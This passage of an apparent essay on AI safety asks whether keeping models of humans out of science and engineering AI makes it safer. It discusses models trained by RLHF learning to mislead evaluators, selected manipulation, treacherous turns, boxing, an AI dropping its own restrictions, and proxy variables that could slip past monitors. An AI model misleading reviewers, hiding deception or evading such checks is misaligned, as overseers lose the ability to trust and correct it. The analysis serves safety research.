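Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise finds strong effects in studies but no evidence of them outside those studies. This is less reassuring for people who supervise AI systems, because their job requires them to read the system's whole case for its own design, which is much more like the conversations in the experiments. Persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants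 again after 5 to 10 months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But even a temporary effect could lead a reviewer to approve a dangerous design.

### What an approval is worth

A human model can also make people's judgement of a system less reliable, even if the system never plans to deceive anyone. This is the independent-audit argument in *Thoughts on Human Models*. Suppose engineers run the transit AI on data from an invented city, then on data from a much stranger one. Its designs look sensible, and it supplies metrics and arguments to support them. Kumar and Garrabrant think that whether the engineers should now build the real thing depends partly on whether the system has a human model. If it does, it may have produced what engineers approve of, which only partly overlaps with good design. They compare this to an exam, where the mark increasingly reflects skill at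 exams rather than knowledge of the subject if a student prepares by studying past papers.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Let g be the share of designs that are good, p the share of good designs that reviewers pass, and q the share of bad designs that they pass. By Bayes' theorem,

P(good | approved) = gp / [ gp + (1 − g)q ]

Suppose that 10% of designs are good and that reviewers pass 95% of those.

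| Bad designs that reviewers pass | Approved designs that are good |
|---|---|
| 5% | 68% |
| 20% | 35% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 95% | 10% |

The top row might describe a system that knows nothing about its reviewers, and the third row a system that has learned what looks good to them. The reviewers are equally careful in both cases and pass the same share of good designs. But an approval multiplies the odds that a design is good by p/q, which falls from 19 in the top row to 1.9 in the third. In the bottom row, approval carries no information because reviewers pass good and bad designs equally often.

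The table is a little unfair to systems with human models because it assumes that they produce no more good designs than systems without them. A system that understands passengers may well design better stations. But for an approval at q = 50% to be worth as much as one at q = 5%, the share of good designs would have to rise from 10% to 53%.

### Proof checkers and experiments as auditors

Some audits don't rely on human judgement. Mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program then checks that every step follows from the previous ones, regardless of how convincing the proof looks. If the checker accepts one faulty proof in a million, and the other figures stay the same, more than 99.99% of accepted proofs are correct, however much the system that wrote them knows about mathematicians.

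The restriction therefore helps much less in machine-checked mathematics than in transit design. Kumar and Garrabrant come close to this reply themselves. They suggest that some technical results from research on human oversight might carry over to systems without human models, if a purely algorithmic system replaced the human feedback.

Even with a proof checker, someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, and a system that translates the problem as well as solving it could prove something subtly easier. Proof checkers also have occasional bugs. A system trained on a checker's verdicts could learn those bugs, just as a system trained on human approval could learn what reviewers miss. Developers can reduce this risk by running finished proofs through a second, separately written checker that wasn't used in training.

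A laboratory can do the same job for a materials system. When Zeni and colleagues made one of MatterGen's crystals and measured it, the result did not depend on whether the design had impressed anyone. But experiments are slow and test only the properties someone decides to measure. The restriction is most useful when people have to approve something long before they can test it properly, as they do with a transit system. Unfortunately, the system often needs information about people for such tasks.

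### Misleading outputs without a plan

The main objection to step 4 is that a system can mislead people without predicting anything about them. Many moths have wing spots that look like eyes and can startle birds. A moth doesn't need to know anything about birds for this to work. The spots became common because birds ate more of the moths without them.

In *planned manipulation*, an AI system predicts how people will react and chooses its output based on that prediction. In *selected manipulation*, an output exploits people's weaknesses because developers debugging the system, or a training procedure, kept whatever people approved of. Both count as manipulation here because the definition concerns how an output influences people, not whether the system intended it. Planned manipulation requires information about people inside the system, where an inspector might find it, but selected manipulation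 can occur when only the people reviewing the outputs have that information.

The outer loop of rejecting designs and revising the system is a selection process of this kind. Its harm depends on what the revisions achieve. Suppose that of 100 designs, 10 are good, 81 have an obvious flaw that reviewers always catch, and 9 have a subtle flaw that they miss half the time. Reviewers pass 95% of the good designs, as before, so 68% of the designs they approve are good, as in the top row of the table. The developers then revise the system until the obvious flaws are gone.

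- If the revisions really fix the 81 designs, 91 are now good, and an approved design is good 95% of the time.
- If the revisions only turn the obvious flaws into subtle ones, 10 are good and 90 have a subtle flaw, and an approved design is good 17% of the time.

The developers would stop seeing obvious flaws in either case. The second result is as bad as if the system had learned what looks good to reviewers, even though it contains no human model. Kumar and Garrabrant worry less about the outer loop because developers revise the system only occasionally, while a system that models its reviewers can optimise against their judgement every time it produces a design.

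### Training on approval

Training can apply this pressure far more often than a team of developers can. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when it does in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way to train language models. The model is rewarded for answers that people prefer, or that an automatic stand-in predicts they would prefer. The researchers used two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. People had 3 minutes to judge each answer or 10 minutes to judge each program, and earned more for judging correctly.

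| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, a model of how people judge such arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, a model of which chatbot replies people prefer | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but people approved of their work 6 to 14 percentage points more often. On the questions, the models became better at inventing evidence and at arguing consistently for a wrong answer. If the share of bad transit designs that reviewers pass rose as much as it did for programs, and the other figures stayed the same, the share of approved designs that are good would fall from 26% to 18%.

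The programming task comes closest to selection without a human model, because nobody judged any programs during training. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues found that people usually check a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model whenever its program passed the problem's two simplest tests. After training, the model's wrong programs often passed every test that the evaluators wrote. They were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so evaluators had to rely more on testing. On average, evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the original model's and judged them less accurately.

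This doesn't prove that a system without any human model would do the same. Both models had learned from human text or code before the experiment began, and their knowledge of people may have helped. But the reward didn't require that knowledge. A program that works in simple cases and is hard to read can fool a hurried evaluator, whatever process produced it. A cleaner experiment would train a program-writing system without any human code and test whether its errors also became harder to spot.

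An inspector looking for thoughts about people may find nothing in a case like this. Wen and colleagues adapted a probing method that had worked almost perfectly (AUROC 99.3%) on a model other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs. It did little better than guessing on the models Wen and colleagues trained. That probe looked for signs of bad behaviour rather than human models. A check for human models could fail even more completely on manipulation that arose through selection, since there may be no human model to detect.

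The researchers' most effective remedy was to reward models for output that was actually correct. Wrong outputs then misled people far less often. Correctness is easier to measure in many technical fields than in politics or marketing, so narrow systems have an advantage whether or not they model people.

### Headlines and altered photographs

A very simple recommender system can select misleading content using very little information about people. A news site's software might try several headlines for each article and keep the one that gets the most clicks. If 4% of readers click on an honest headline and 6% on a misleading one, the software keeps the misleading one. The program that writes the headlines could be combining phrases at random. The only information about readers is a table of click counts. Strictly speaking, this table is a human model because it can predict what people will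 do, but it contains nothing about what they believe or why they click. Large commercial recommenders build detailed profiles of their users, so any manipulation by them is poor evidence about systems without human models.

Some outputs can influence people even when no human reactions were used to select them. Researchers at Google reported an example in *Nature Communications* in 2023. They made tiny changes to photographs to push image-recognition networks towards a particular wrong answer, such as "cat" for a picture of a vase. Then they showed people two altered versions of the same photograph and asked which looked more like a cat. People chose the version with the "cat" changes more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

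The calculation used only the networks, which had no information about who would see the pictures. The effect carried over to people, apparently because human vision responds to some of the same patterns. It was small, and the networks had some human influence because they had learned from photographs that people had labelled. Still, a developer who optimises designs against an automatic score could produce designs that also fool people, if the score and the reviewers share a weakness. The two simple tests in the programming experiment were a score of this kind.

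Google DeepMind also found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not reliably match how much it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending* describes the experiment, in which 10,101 people took part and the Gemini 3 Pro model promoted a position on public policy, personal finance or health. The model used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3% of its replies when the researchers told it to manipulate people, and in 8.8% when it had a hidden goal but no such instruction. Supervisors who want to know whether a system misleads people therefore have to measure its effect on people as well as inspect the system.

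### Harms that the restriction reduces, and harms that it leaves

Selection can make a system's ordinary errors harder to notice, because those errors occur thousands of times and someone or something judges each one. It is much less suited to producing a deception that has to succeed on the first attempt. A system that behaves well through every test and then exploits a single lapse by its supervisors needs to recognise the lapse and predict what they will miss. A system that invents a different cover story for each supervisor and keeps the stories consistent needs to do the same. Safety researchers worry most about this kind of manipulation, because people may get no opportunity to correct it. A system that really had no human model would be much less capable of it. Step 4 is therefore more plausible for catastrophes than for everyday errors, most of which involve no plan to deceive.

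The restriction also limits the damage from some bugs, such as a reversed objective. In 2019, OpenAI reported that a coding mistake had reversed the reward while it was training a language model on human ratings. Raters had given very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write nothing else, and the researchers didn't discover this until training had finished overnight. The same mistake in a crystal generator would only have produced unstable crystals.

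Selected manipulation and honest mistakes can both still occur without human models. Developers have to address selected manipulation by other means, such as rewarding correct results instead of approval and keeping some reviewers out of development so that nobody adjusts the system to satisfy them. The lack of human models could make honest mistakes more likely, because the system might leave out something that any person would have mentioned, such as that passengers won't use a station they find frightening. A system without human models might also break into a computer or disable a software monitor, since these tasks can depend entirely on technical knowledge.

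Excluding human models from a system does very little to stop people from using it to mislead others. A company could run a materials simulation a thousand times, publish the most favourable result and hide the rest. The system would not need a human model for this, because the company's staff already know what investors want to see.

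## Could the system come to model people after it passed the check?

A system could start modeling people after it passes the check. It could infer facts about people from the problems it has to solve, learn them from documents and tools, build a second system that contains those facts, or become capable enough to search for them.

### What a set of problems reveals about the people who set it

People leave traces of what they want in the places where they live and work. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, wrote an algorithm that infers these preferences from a single snapshot. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) illustrates the idea with a robot that can reach its goal along a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet is pristine, people must have avoided walking on it, so the robot should probably avoid it too. The algorithm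 looks for preferences that would make the histories that could have led to the snapshot likely. In small test environments, it inferred both which side effects to avoid and how people wanted things arranged.

Kumar and Garrabrant cited this work in *Thoughts on Human Models* when they warned that tasks leak information about their origins. But the algorithm assumes from the start that a person with preferences has been acting in the environment. A system that had never encountered people would have to come up with that idea itself.

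Engineering problems contain similar traces of the people who set them. A capable system trained on a few hundred design problems that consist only of numbers and shapes could still work out a good deal about those people.

| Feature of the problems | What a solver could infer |
|---|---|
| Temperatures start at 0 where water freezes and reach 100 where it boils | The setters live with liquid water, at a particular air pressure |
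| Handles are 30 to 40 mm thick and turn with little force | The users have a grip of about that size and limited strength |
| Shelves must hold twice their expected load, but lift cables ten times theirs | The setters care much more about what rides in the lift than about what sits on the shelf |
| Specifications limit weight and cost but never mention corrosion | The setters may not check for corrosion |

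The first two rows concern bodies and surroundings, so they are not a human model. The third reveals something about what people want, and the fourth something they might overlook. Suppose setters who cared about corrosion would mention it in a fifth of their problems. The chance that they would leave it out of 30 problems in a row is 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1%. A solver that started from even odds would then assign a probability of about 99.9% to the setters not caring about corrosion. However, they might work in dry air, where corrosion is no danger. To conclude that they are careless, the solver would need another clue, such as a problem that puts bare steel in salt water.

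Developers can remove some of these clues by converting every problem to arbitrary units or having a computer pick the dimensions at random. Safety margins are harder to remove because a correct design needs the right margin.

### Can developers make the leak negligible?

A forum post from 2022, *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy*, argues that they can. It borrows a test from the researcher davidad, in which the developer uses only training inputs that would be just as likely if octopus-like minds had built the AI in a universe with different physics. For such inputs D,

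P(D | humans built the system) = P(D | octopuses built it)

No matter how intelligent the system is, D then gives it no reason to believe in humans rather than octopuses. Games of Go that a program plays against itself pass the test. The post adds that the program must have no access to clocks, networks or random numbers, because these could reveal facts about the machine and its surroundings.

The reasoning is sound for inputs that pass the test, but the inputs needed for most useful work would fail it. One commenter replied that the format and range of science problems would probably reveal something about human technology and psychology. Another gave the example of designing faster computer chips, for which the system would need to know in detail how current factories work, which tools are available and what counts as a working chip, ideally with some discussion in English. Hardly any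 of this would be the same in the octopus universe. The post's author conceded that the loss of performance might be a big concern.

People also disagree about how much a very capable system could infer from a small leak. In Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message*, humanity receives pictures from another universe, encoded in flickering stars at one bit per second. The first picture contains about 4 million bits. Over a very long time, people work out the senders' physics, guess at their psychology and plan how to persuade them to open a way out. Humanity represents an AI in the story, and the senders represent its developers.

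The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, objects that intelligence cannot replace observations that isolate the thing being studied. Yudkowsky suggests in a story that a superintelligence would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a video of a falling apple. But the gravitational pull between two apples half a metre apart is billions of times weaker than a gentle breeze, so the video contains no usable evidence of it. More footage would not help much, since each extra frame adds less than the one before.

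A set of engineering problems is better evidence about people than the video is about gravity, because people chose most of the numbers in it. But most of those choices reflect technical needs and habits, whereas the senders in Yudkowsky's story were deliberately showing their world. Thousands more problems about shelves would therefore reveal very little about how a reviewer reacts to a false excuse. The leak in pure mathematics is probably too small to support manipulation, but it is harder to be confident about engineering. Christiano, in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, thought moderate leakage might be fine but said it would make him quite uncomfortable.

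### Learning from inputs with frozen weights

Freezing the weights after an inspection prevents further training from adding a human model to them, but a network can also learn from its input. One example is TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, trained it on about 100 million artificial tables. A program generated these from random networks of cause and effect, so none described anything real. For a real problem, a user gives TabPFN a table of known cases together with the new ones, and it predicts the missing values in a single pass, without changing its weights. In 2.8 seconds, it outperformed a combination of the best earlier methods that had been tuned for four hours.

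*Seldon TFM family* (2026), which introduces newer networks of this kind, gives the formula that they approximate:

p(y* | x*, D) = ∫ p(y* | x*, φ) p(φ | D) dφ

Here D is the table of known cases, x* is a new case and y* is the value to predict. Each φ is a process that might have produced the table. The integral averages the predictions of all these processes, giving more weight to those that fit D. Training determines which processes the average includes, and everything the network learns about the actual subject comes from D.

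The subject of TabPFN's predictions can therefore change from one run to the next. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) uses TabPFN to predict the properties of energetic materials, a class that includes explosives. *Screening for Cough Variant Asthma Using the TabPFN Model* uses it to identify patients with a form of asthma from routine laboratory tests. Neither task involves anyone's beliefs or wishes. But a user could also supply a table of past reports that lists each one's length, its number of charts and whether reviewers approved it. TabPFN would then predict the reviewers' decisions, even if an inspector had correctly found no model of humans in its weights.

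Examining the activations on technical inputs would not have revealed this either. kh (2026) points out in *kh's Shortform* that the same internal variable can represent very different things on different inputs. An activation that tracks density in a table of materials might track leniency in a table of reviews.

TabPFN reads only tables, while a system that does research would probably also read papers, code and the output of its tools. Such a system could learn from an error message like "ask the safety team for access" that a safety team exists and controls something the system was trying to use. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use biology they had never learned if the prompt supplied it. If a system keeps notes between tasks, it can combine many small facts from what it reads.

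### Building another model

A system can stay within the limits on its own reasoning and still create another system that models people. This is Hubinger's main objection to relying on the sandbox condition alone. Suppose a laboratory asks a materials system to predict which recipes for new compounds will work. The system writes a learning program and runs it on the laboratory's records. The program learns that recipes fail more often when certain technicians carry them out late on a Friday. The new program now contains a model of human behavior, but a monitor reading the materials system's activations would find no thoughts about people, because that system has reasoned only about algorithms and error rates.

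Hubinger treats this as a severe case of a general problem. When a model learns how to learn, a safety guarantee for that model does not automatically extend to the models it finds. TabPFN is a mild example, because its training produced a learning algorithm that effectively builds a new predictor for every table.

He considers two remedies but is not sure that either is right. One is to prevent the trained model from running its own search for ways to achieve a goal. That could exclude much design work, which often requires such a search. The other is to allow only *myopic* search, which chooses outputs by a fixed standard and not by their consequences. A myopic program might model the technicians well enough to predict their mistakes, but it would have no incentive to influence them. Human models may therefore still appear under this remedy, and safety depends on the program having no incentive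 to misuse them. Garrabrant, however, doubted that interpretability could ever distinguish harmful purposes from harmless ones.

For systems that don't improve themselves, Arbital suggests treating the problem as part of a general effort to prevent a system from modifying itself or creating other agents. A self-modifying system would need a test that screens every change it could make to itself and every subprogram it could write.

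### Growing capability

None of these routes requires a system that sets out to learn about people. In his 2021 conversation with Garrabrant, Shah described one that does. He mostly accepted that a technical system somewhat more capable than people would be safer without human models. Such a system could not carry out a *treacherous turn*, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to succeed at betraying its operators. He was much more worried about systems far beyond that level:

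1. A very capable system may have goals, or at least developers should worry that it does.
2. More resources would help it achieve them.
3. To get resources, it has reason to learn about the outside world, which contains people.
4. It could learn about people very quickly.
5. It could then carry out a treacherous turn.

Step 4 depends on what the system can observe as well as how capable it is. If titotal is right, even a superintelligence needs relevant evidence. An internet connection would supply an enormous amount, but a stream of crystal problems might never supply enough.

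Garrabrant replied that he wanted to use these restricted systems only for a limited period, to develop technology that makes the rest of the problem easier. At some point, people would still have to get human values into the systems that shape the future. His example, which he called silly, was to turn Jupiter into a supercomputer, invent a way to scan brains, and run an enormous number of simulated people who consult one another. Shah did not object to postponing the problem, and agreed that nobody needs a system as intelligent as physics allows.

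This reply works only if some technology is both useful enough to end the period and achievable by a system below the dangerous level. Garrabrant's example may not meet the second condition, because he suspected that it would take a system far beyond the level Shah considered fairly safe. Both admitted that they had no good way to estimate such levels.

### What a lasting ban would require

If the restriction had to last, developers would need a reliable way to recognise every attempt to model a mind. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Epistemic exclusion*, explains why this is difficult. An epistemic exclusion is a hypothetical limit that makes an AI leave some part of reality out of its model of the world, or represent it only crudely. Such a limit is hard to impose because most facts are connected to many others. Yudkowsky asks how an AI could predict everything extremely well except the contents of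 your basement. If it were simply banned from modelling the basement, it would probably construct something that did the same job but was not technically a model of the basement. He also imagines an excellent mathematician that must never know whether 333 is prime. It might have to avoid a standard trick with digits whenever it saw that number, and it is unclear what it should do when someone asks for 3 × (100 + 10 + 1).

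The same thing could happen in the laboratory. A system that is not allowed to model technicians could introduce a quantity called "equipment drift", which rises during the day, falls after lunch and peaks on Friday afternoons. With enough refinement, equipment drift would predict the technicians' mistakes as well as a model of tired people would. A detector trained on ordinary representations of people might never flag it.

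The ban also has to remain in place when the system modifies its own code. Yudkowsky calls such a ban *reflectively stable*, which here means that the system's goals do not favor modeling the forbidden subject. If they did, the system would have a reason to drop the ban from its next version. In 2015 he wrote that nobody had investigated how to achieve this.

Even a system with good goals might remove such a ban. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* imagines an AI that cannot think about distant hostile superintelligences and notices this gap in its thinking. Its makers may have installed the block to protect it, or a hostile superintelligence may have installed it while posing as them. If the AI's goals include serving its real makers, it has a reason to remove the block and find out who installed it. The post offers only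 this scenario and acknowledges obvious objections to generalising from it. A ban on modelling people might be even more vulnerable to this reasoning, since the system could not investigate who had imposed the ban without thinking about them.

Yudkowsky adds that an exclusion may only need to be good enough for its practical purpose. The laboratory could accept somewhat worse predictions for Friday afternoons and stop rewarding the system for improving them. That would remove most of the pressure to invent equipment drift. This approach is much easier than demanding perfect accuracy about everything else and complete ignorance of people, but it does not make the ban reflectively stable.

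### Frozen weights, restricted inputs and repeated checks

Without a lasting ban, developers would have to rely on ordinary precautions, and each of them works better against some routes than others.

| Route | Frozen weights | Restricted inputs | Repeated checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference from problems | Keep new traces out of the weights, but leave old ones in place | Reduce the traces if a computer generates the problems | Need to look for what the problems reveal about their setters |
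| Documents and tools | Don't prevent learning within a task | Work well if the system can do without free text | Need to cover real inputs and any stored notes |
| Building another model | Don't affect the programs it writes | Leave a new program little to learn about people | Need to cover every program it creates |
| Growing capability | Stop growth through training, but not through better tools or more computing time | Slow down learning about people | Need to be frequent |

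Restricting inputs is the most effective safeguard, and developers can sometimes calculate how much it limits what the system can learn about people. If a crystal generator receives a single 16-bit number per run and keeps nothing afterwards, it can learn at most 16 bits about its users from that input. A thousand-word document contains several thousand bits. For systems that need richer inputs, Hubinger also proposes training the system to halt when it meets a situation too unlike its training. This might stop a materials system that received a novel, but it could miss a supervisor's remark in a log file, because the file would still look much like any other.

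The timing of checks matters because a system that has begun to deceive people may also begin to hide it. Hubinger therefore wants checks to be regular enough to catch deception as soon as it appears. Suppose a system takes a time t to get from first modelling its supervisors to hiding that it does so, and developers check it at longer intervals T. If each check detects the human model with probability d, then

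P(caught in time) = d × t/T

With t = 6 hours, weekly checks and d = 90%, the chance of detection is about 3%. Hourly checks would give the developers about six attempts. Nobody knows what t would be for a real system, but it would probably shrink as systems became more capable.

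## What does the restriction cost in capability?

Keeping models of humans out of a system may make it worse at its subject. How much worse depends mostly on whether a network can learn the subject without records of what people wrote or did. The restriction also rules out some tasks entirely and gives people more work, because they have to state each problem precisely enough for a system that can't infer what they meant.

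### Learning from measurements

Some of the most useful scientific AI systems already come close to meeting the restriction. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. It learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured and from the sequences of related proteins, but not from text. In 2020, DeepMind entered it in a contest to predict structures that nobody had published. Its typical error along a protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, which is less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best entry's typical error was 2.8 ångströms.

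GraphCast, a weather model that DeepMind published in 2023, learned from 39 years of weather data. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours ahead, and repeats this with its own predictions until it reaches ten days. GraphCast was more accurate than the leading physics-based forecast on 90% of the 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast time that DeepMind tested. A ten-day forecast took less than a minute on one chip.

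In subjects like these, the restriction probably reduces capability very little, since human writing contains almost none of the information the network needs. For example, textbooks don't list the positions of the atoms in a protein that nobody has studied. MatterGen and TabPFN also learned their tasks without text, and researchers were still applying networks of both kinds to new problems in 2026.

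The success of AlphaFold and GraphCast doesn't show how narrow systems compare with language models, because they beat other scientific software, not a language model trained on the same measurements with similar effort. A general AI agent that needs a protein's shape can also run AlphaFold, then read the literature on the protein and plan an experiment. A system that has to stay ignorant of people could predict the shape equally well, but it couldn't read the literature.

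### Mathematics from 2024 to 2026

Mathematics looks like an ideal subject for a system without human models, because a theorem is true or false whatever anyone thinks of it. In January 2024, DeepMind's AlphaGeometry showed that such a system could reach a high standard in one branch. It learned from theorems that a computer had generated:

1. A program draws a random figure made of points, lines and circles.
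2. A rule-based engine deduces everything it can about the figure.
3. For each conclusion, the program works backwards to find which parts of the figure the proof needed.
4. If the proof needed a point that the theorem itself doesn't mention, the program records that point as a useful addition.
5. A small language model trains on 100 million of these theorems and proofs, and learns to suggest additions when the engine gets stuck.

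AlphaGeometry, which was trained without human proofs, solved 25 of 30 past olympiad geometry problems within the contest's time limits, about as many as an average gold medallist.

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which school students attempt six problems. In July 2024, DeepMind solved four of that year's problems, enough for a silver medal, using an improved AlphaGeometry and a second system, AlphaProof, which searches for proofs in the formal language Lean. A year later, an experimental language model from OpenAI solved five, enough for gold. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei, who credited general-purpose training methods rather than anything designed for olympiads. His colleague Jerry Tworek said OpenAI had done very little work on the model specifically for the contest.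 DeepMind also switched to a general model in 2025, a version of Gemini, and got the same score.

| | DeepMind, 2024 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 28 of 42 | 35 of 42 |
| Form of the problems | People translated them into formal language | Ordinary text |
| Time | Up to three days for one problem | Two sessions of 4.5 hours |
| Method | Pre-trained language model, with search and formal proof | General language model, without tools |

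In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number could grow only slightly faster than n. The model constructed sets of points with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for a fixed δ above zero. OpenAI (2026) describes it as a general-purpose reasoning model that was not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem.

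An internal version of Astra, which OpenAI called its next major model, produced ten more major results. Finding them cost roughly $2,000 in tokens, according to OpenAI's announcement, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. In September, an internal OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Its proof, which OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), shows that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time.

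A large number of AI-generated mathematical results appeared in October. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them to an "internal frontier model" that used, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts results on 372 of about 4,000 problems attempted, including full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%. It estimates very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000.

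Later that month, OpenAI proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. OpenAI announced both results in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. Trying all the settings takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that every algorithm needs at least 2^(sn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed s above zero. The new algorithms need only 2^(o(n)) steps, where o(n) is a function that grows more slowly than n.

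Anthropic's refutation, *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), credits the core algorithm to an internal Claude research model that wrote 14 million tokens with no human input. The paper's provenance statement gives no details of the model's training, but Claude models generally learn from a great deal of human text, so this one presumably did too. OpenAI's May announcement is the most explicit about what kind of system did the work. In October, OpenAI said it was working to release the model behind that month's bulk results, which suggests that the model is a general product rather than a dedicated theorem prover.

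### What these comparisons leave unmeasured

None of this evidence measures how much capability a system loses when human text is left out of its training. AlphaProof also started from a language model trained on human text, so the olympiad results are not a clean comparison of narrow and general systems. The change between 2024 and 2025 is evidence about specialised methods, but hardly any evidence about systems that do not model humans. The original AlphaGeometry is a better example of such a system, but it covered only one branch of mathematics.

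The comparison also mixes the effect of the data with the effects of computing power and effort. AI companies spend most of their money on general models, which have far more potential customers than a theorem prover. A prover with the same budget might do much better than any that exists. The budgets are hard to compare. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks* reports that OpenAI had not disclosed its 2025 model's architecture, cost per problem or the form of its training data.

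Go offers a cleaner comparison. In 2017, DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero entirely by self-play, and it won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same basic design but had started from human games. Removing the human games did not visibly weaken the system, and it found strong moves that professionals had not considered.

Proofs may be different from Go, where even a beginner gets useful feedback. Two players who move at random will still finish a game with a winner, which gives them a result to learn from. Random attempts at a hard theorem all fail in the same way. Suppose a proof has 10 steps, each with 1,000 options, only one of which is right. Blind guessing succeeds about once in 1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ attempts. A network that has learned to put half of its probability on the right option at each step succeeds about once in 2¹⁰ ≈ 1,000 attempts.

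Human proofs are an excellent source of that kind of guidance. AlphaGeometry instead got it by deducing theorems from random figures, which works when an engine can quickly deduce most of the interesting facts. It is less clear how well random deduction would work in subjects where the useful theorems depend on long chains of definitions that mathematicians chose carefully.

On the unit-distance problem, OpenAI's model used mathematics that an AI system without human text would have to get some other way. Erdős's best arrangement of points was a rescaled square grid, which mathematicians can describe with the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are integers. The model replaced these with larger number systems that have more symmetries and so produce more pairs of points at distance one. To prove that suitable number systems exist, it used a deep theory that humans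 had already developed in algebraic number theory. An AI system without human writings would have to rediscover this theory or be given a formalized version.

However, the model needed broad knowledge of mathematics, not knowledge of people. A prover trained on a large formal library covering many branches of mathematics might have found the same connection, and such a library contains far less information about people than the internet does.

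A direct measurement would need two networks with the same design. One would first train on ordinary text, and the other on proofs and puzzles that a computer had generated. Both would then practise on the same formal problems, with Lean checking their answers. Let S(C) be the share of new problems that a network solves after training with an amount C of computing power. The cost of leaving out human text is then the factor k for which

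S_without(kC) = S_with(C)

If k were 3, a well-funded developer could afford the restriction. If k were 10,000, or if the network without text stopped improving at a lower level, the restriction would rule out competitive research mathematics, at least with that method. A third network, trained only on a formal library, would show how much of the benefit of human text comes from the mathematics in it.

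The olympiad and research results give no estimate of k. The filtering experiments described earlier do not give one either, because they left most of the text about people in place.

### Work that a STEM AI could not do

Hubinger distinguishes *training competitiveness*, which is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training method without losing that lead, from *performance competitiveness*, which is whether the finished system would do what people want advanced AI for. For STEM AI, training competitiveness depends on how hard scientific problems are for machine learning compared with language or robotics, which he left open in 2020. The mathematical results of 2026 remove some of the doubt about how hard the problems are, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a system could solve them without human text.

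Hubinger thinks that confining a system to science and engineering could massively limit its uses. It could not teach a class, negotiate a contract or run a company. It might also do worse at some technical jobs. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that automating certain kinds of thinking may require copying aspects of human cognition, and that information about what people prefer may be hard to separate from those aspects.

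But solving a few technical problems could be worth more than all the capabilities lost to the restriction. Hubinger thinks the economic gains from work on problems like protein folding and nanotechnology could easily exceed those from any other form of advanced AI. He also mentions curing major diseases. He considers STEM AI a possible substitute for a general system if someone wants advanced AI mainly for these benefits.

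Hubinger's more serious objection is that STEM AI can't help align other AI systems, because its safety depends on never thinking about humans and alignment aims to get AI systems to do what humans want. He thinks none of his other ten proposals has this problem. A STEM AI could speed up the design of chips and learning algorithms, which would make it easier for anyone to build a powerful general system without making that system any more likely to be safe. He compares this to a *vulnerable world*, Bostrom's term for a civilisation whose technology makes its own devastation likely by default.

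To illustrate the worry with invented numbers, suppose that people are four years away from building a dangerously capable general system and three years away from knowing how to align it. If a STEM AI cuts the four years to two but doesn't speed up alignment, the dangerous system arrives a year before the solution does.

Some alignment research is mathematics, so "can't be used to do alignment work" is probably a little too strong. ARC's attempt to explain a network with 432 weights can be scored exactly and requires no knowledge of people. *Thoughts on Human Models* also lists safety research that doesn't rely on human models, such as work on safely interruptible systems, measuring side effects and containment. If problems like these made up half of the three years of alignment work and a STEM AI solved them ten times as fast, the total would fall to 1.65 years, and the solution would arrive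 first after all. But people would still have to judge whether each theorem captured what they cared about, and this judging may well be the slower half of the work.

The danger also depends on what other AI systems are doing. If general models are already speeding up AI research, a STEM AI adds less to the pace than if it had come first. In its May announcement, OpenAI said that AI was about to take a very serious role in the creative parts of research, especially AI research.

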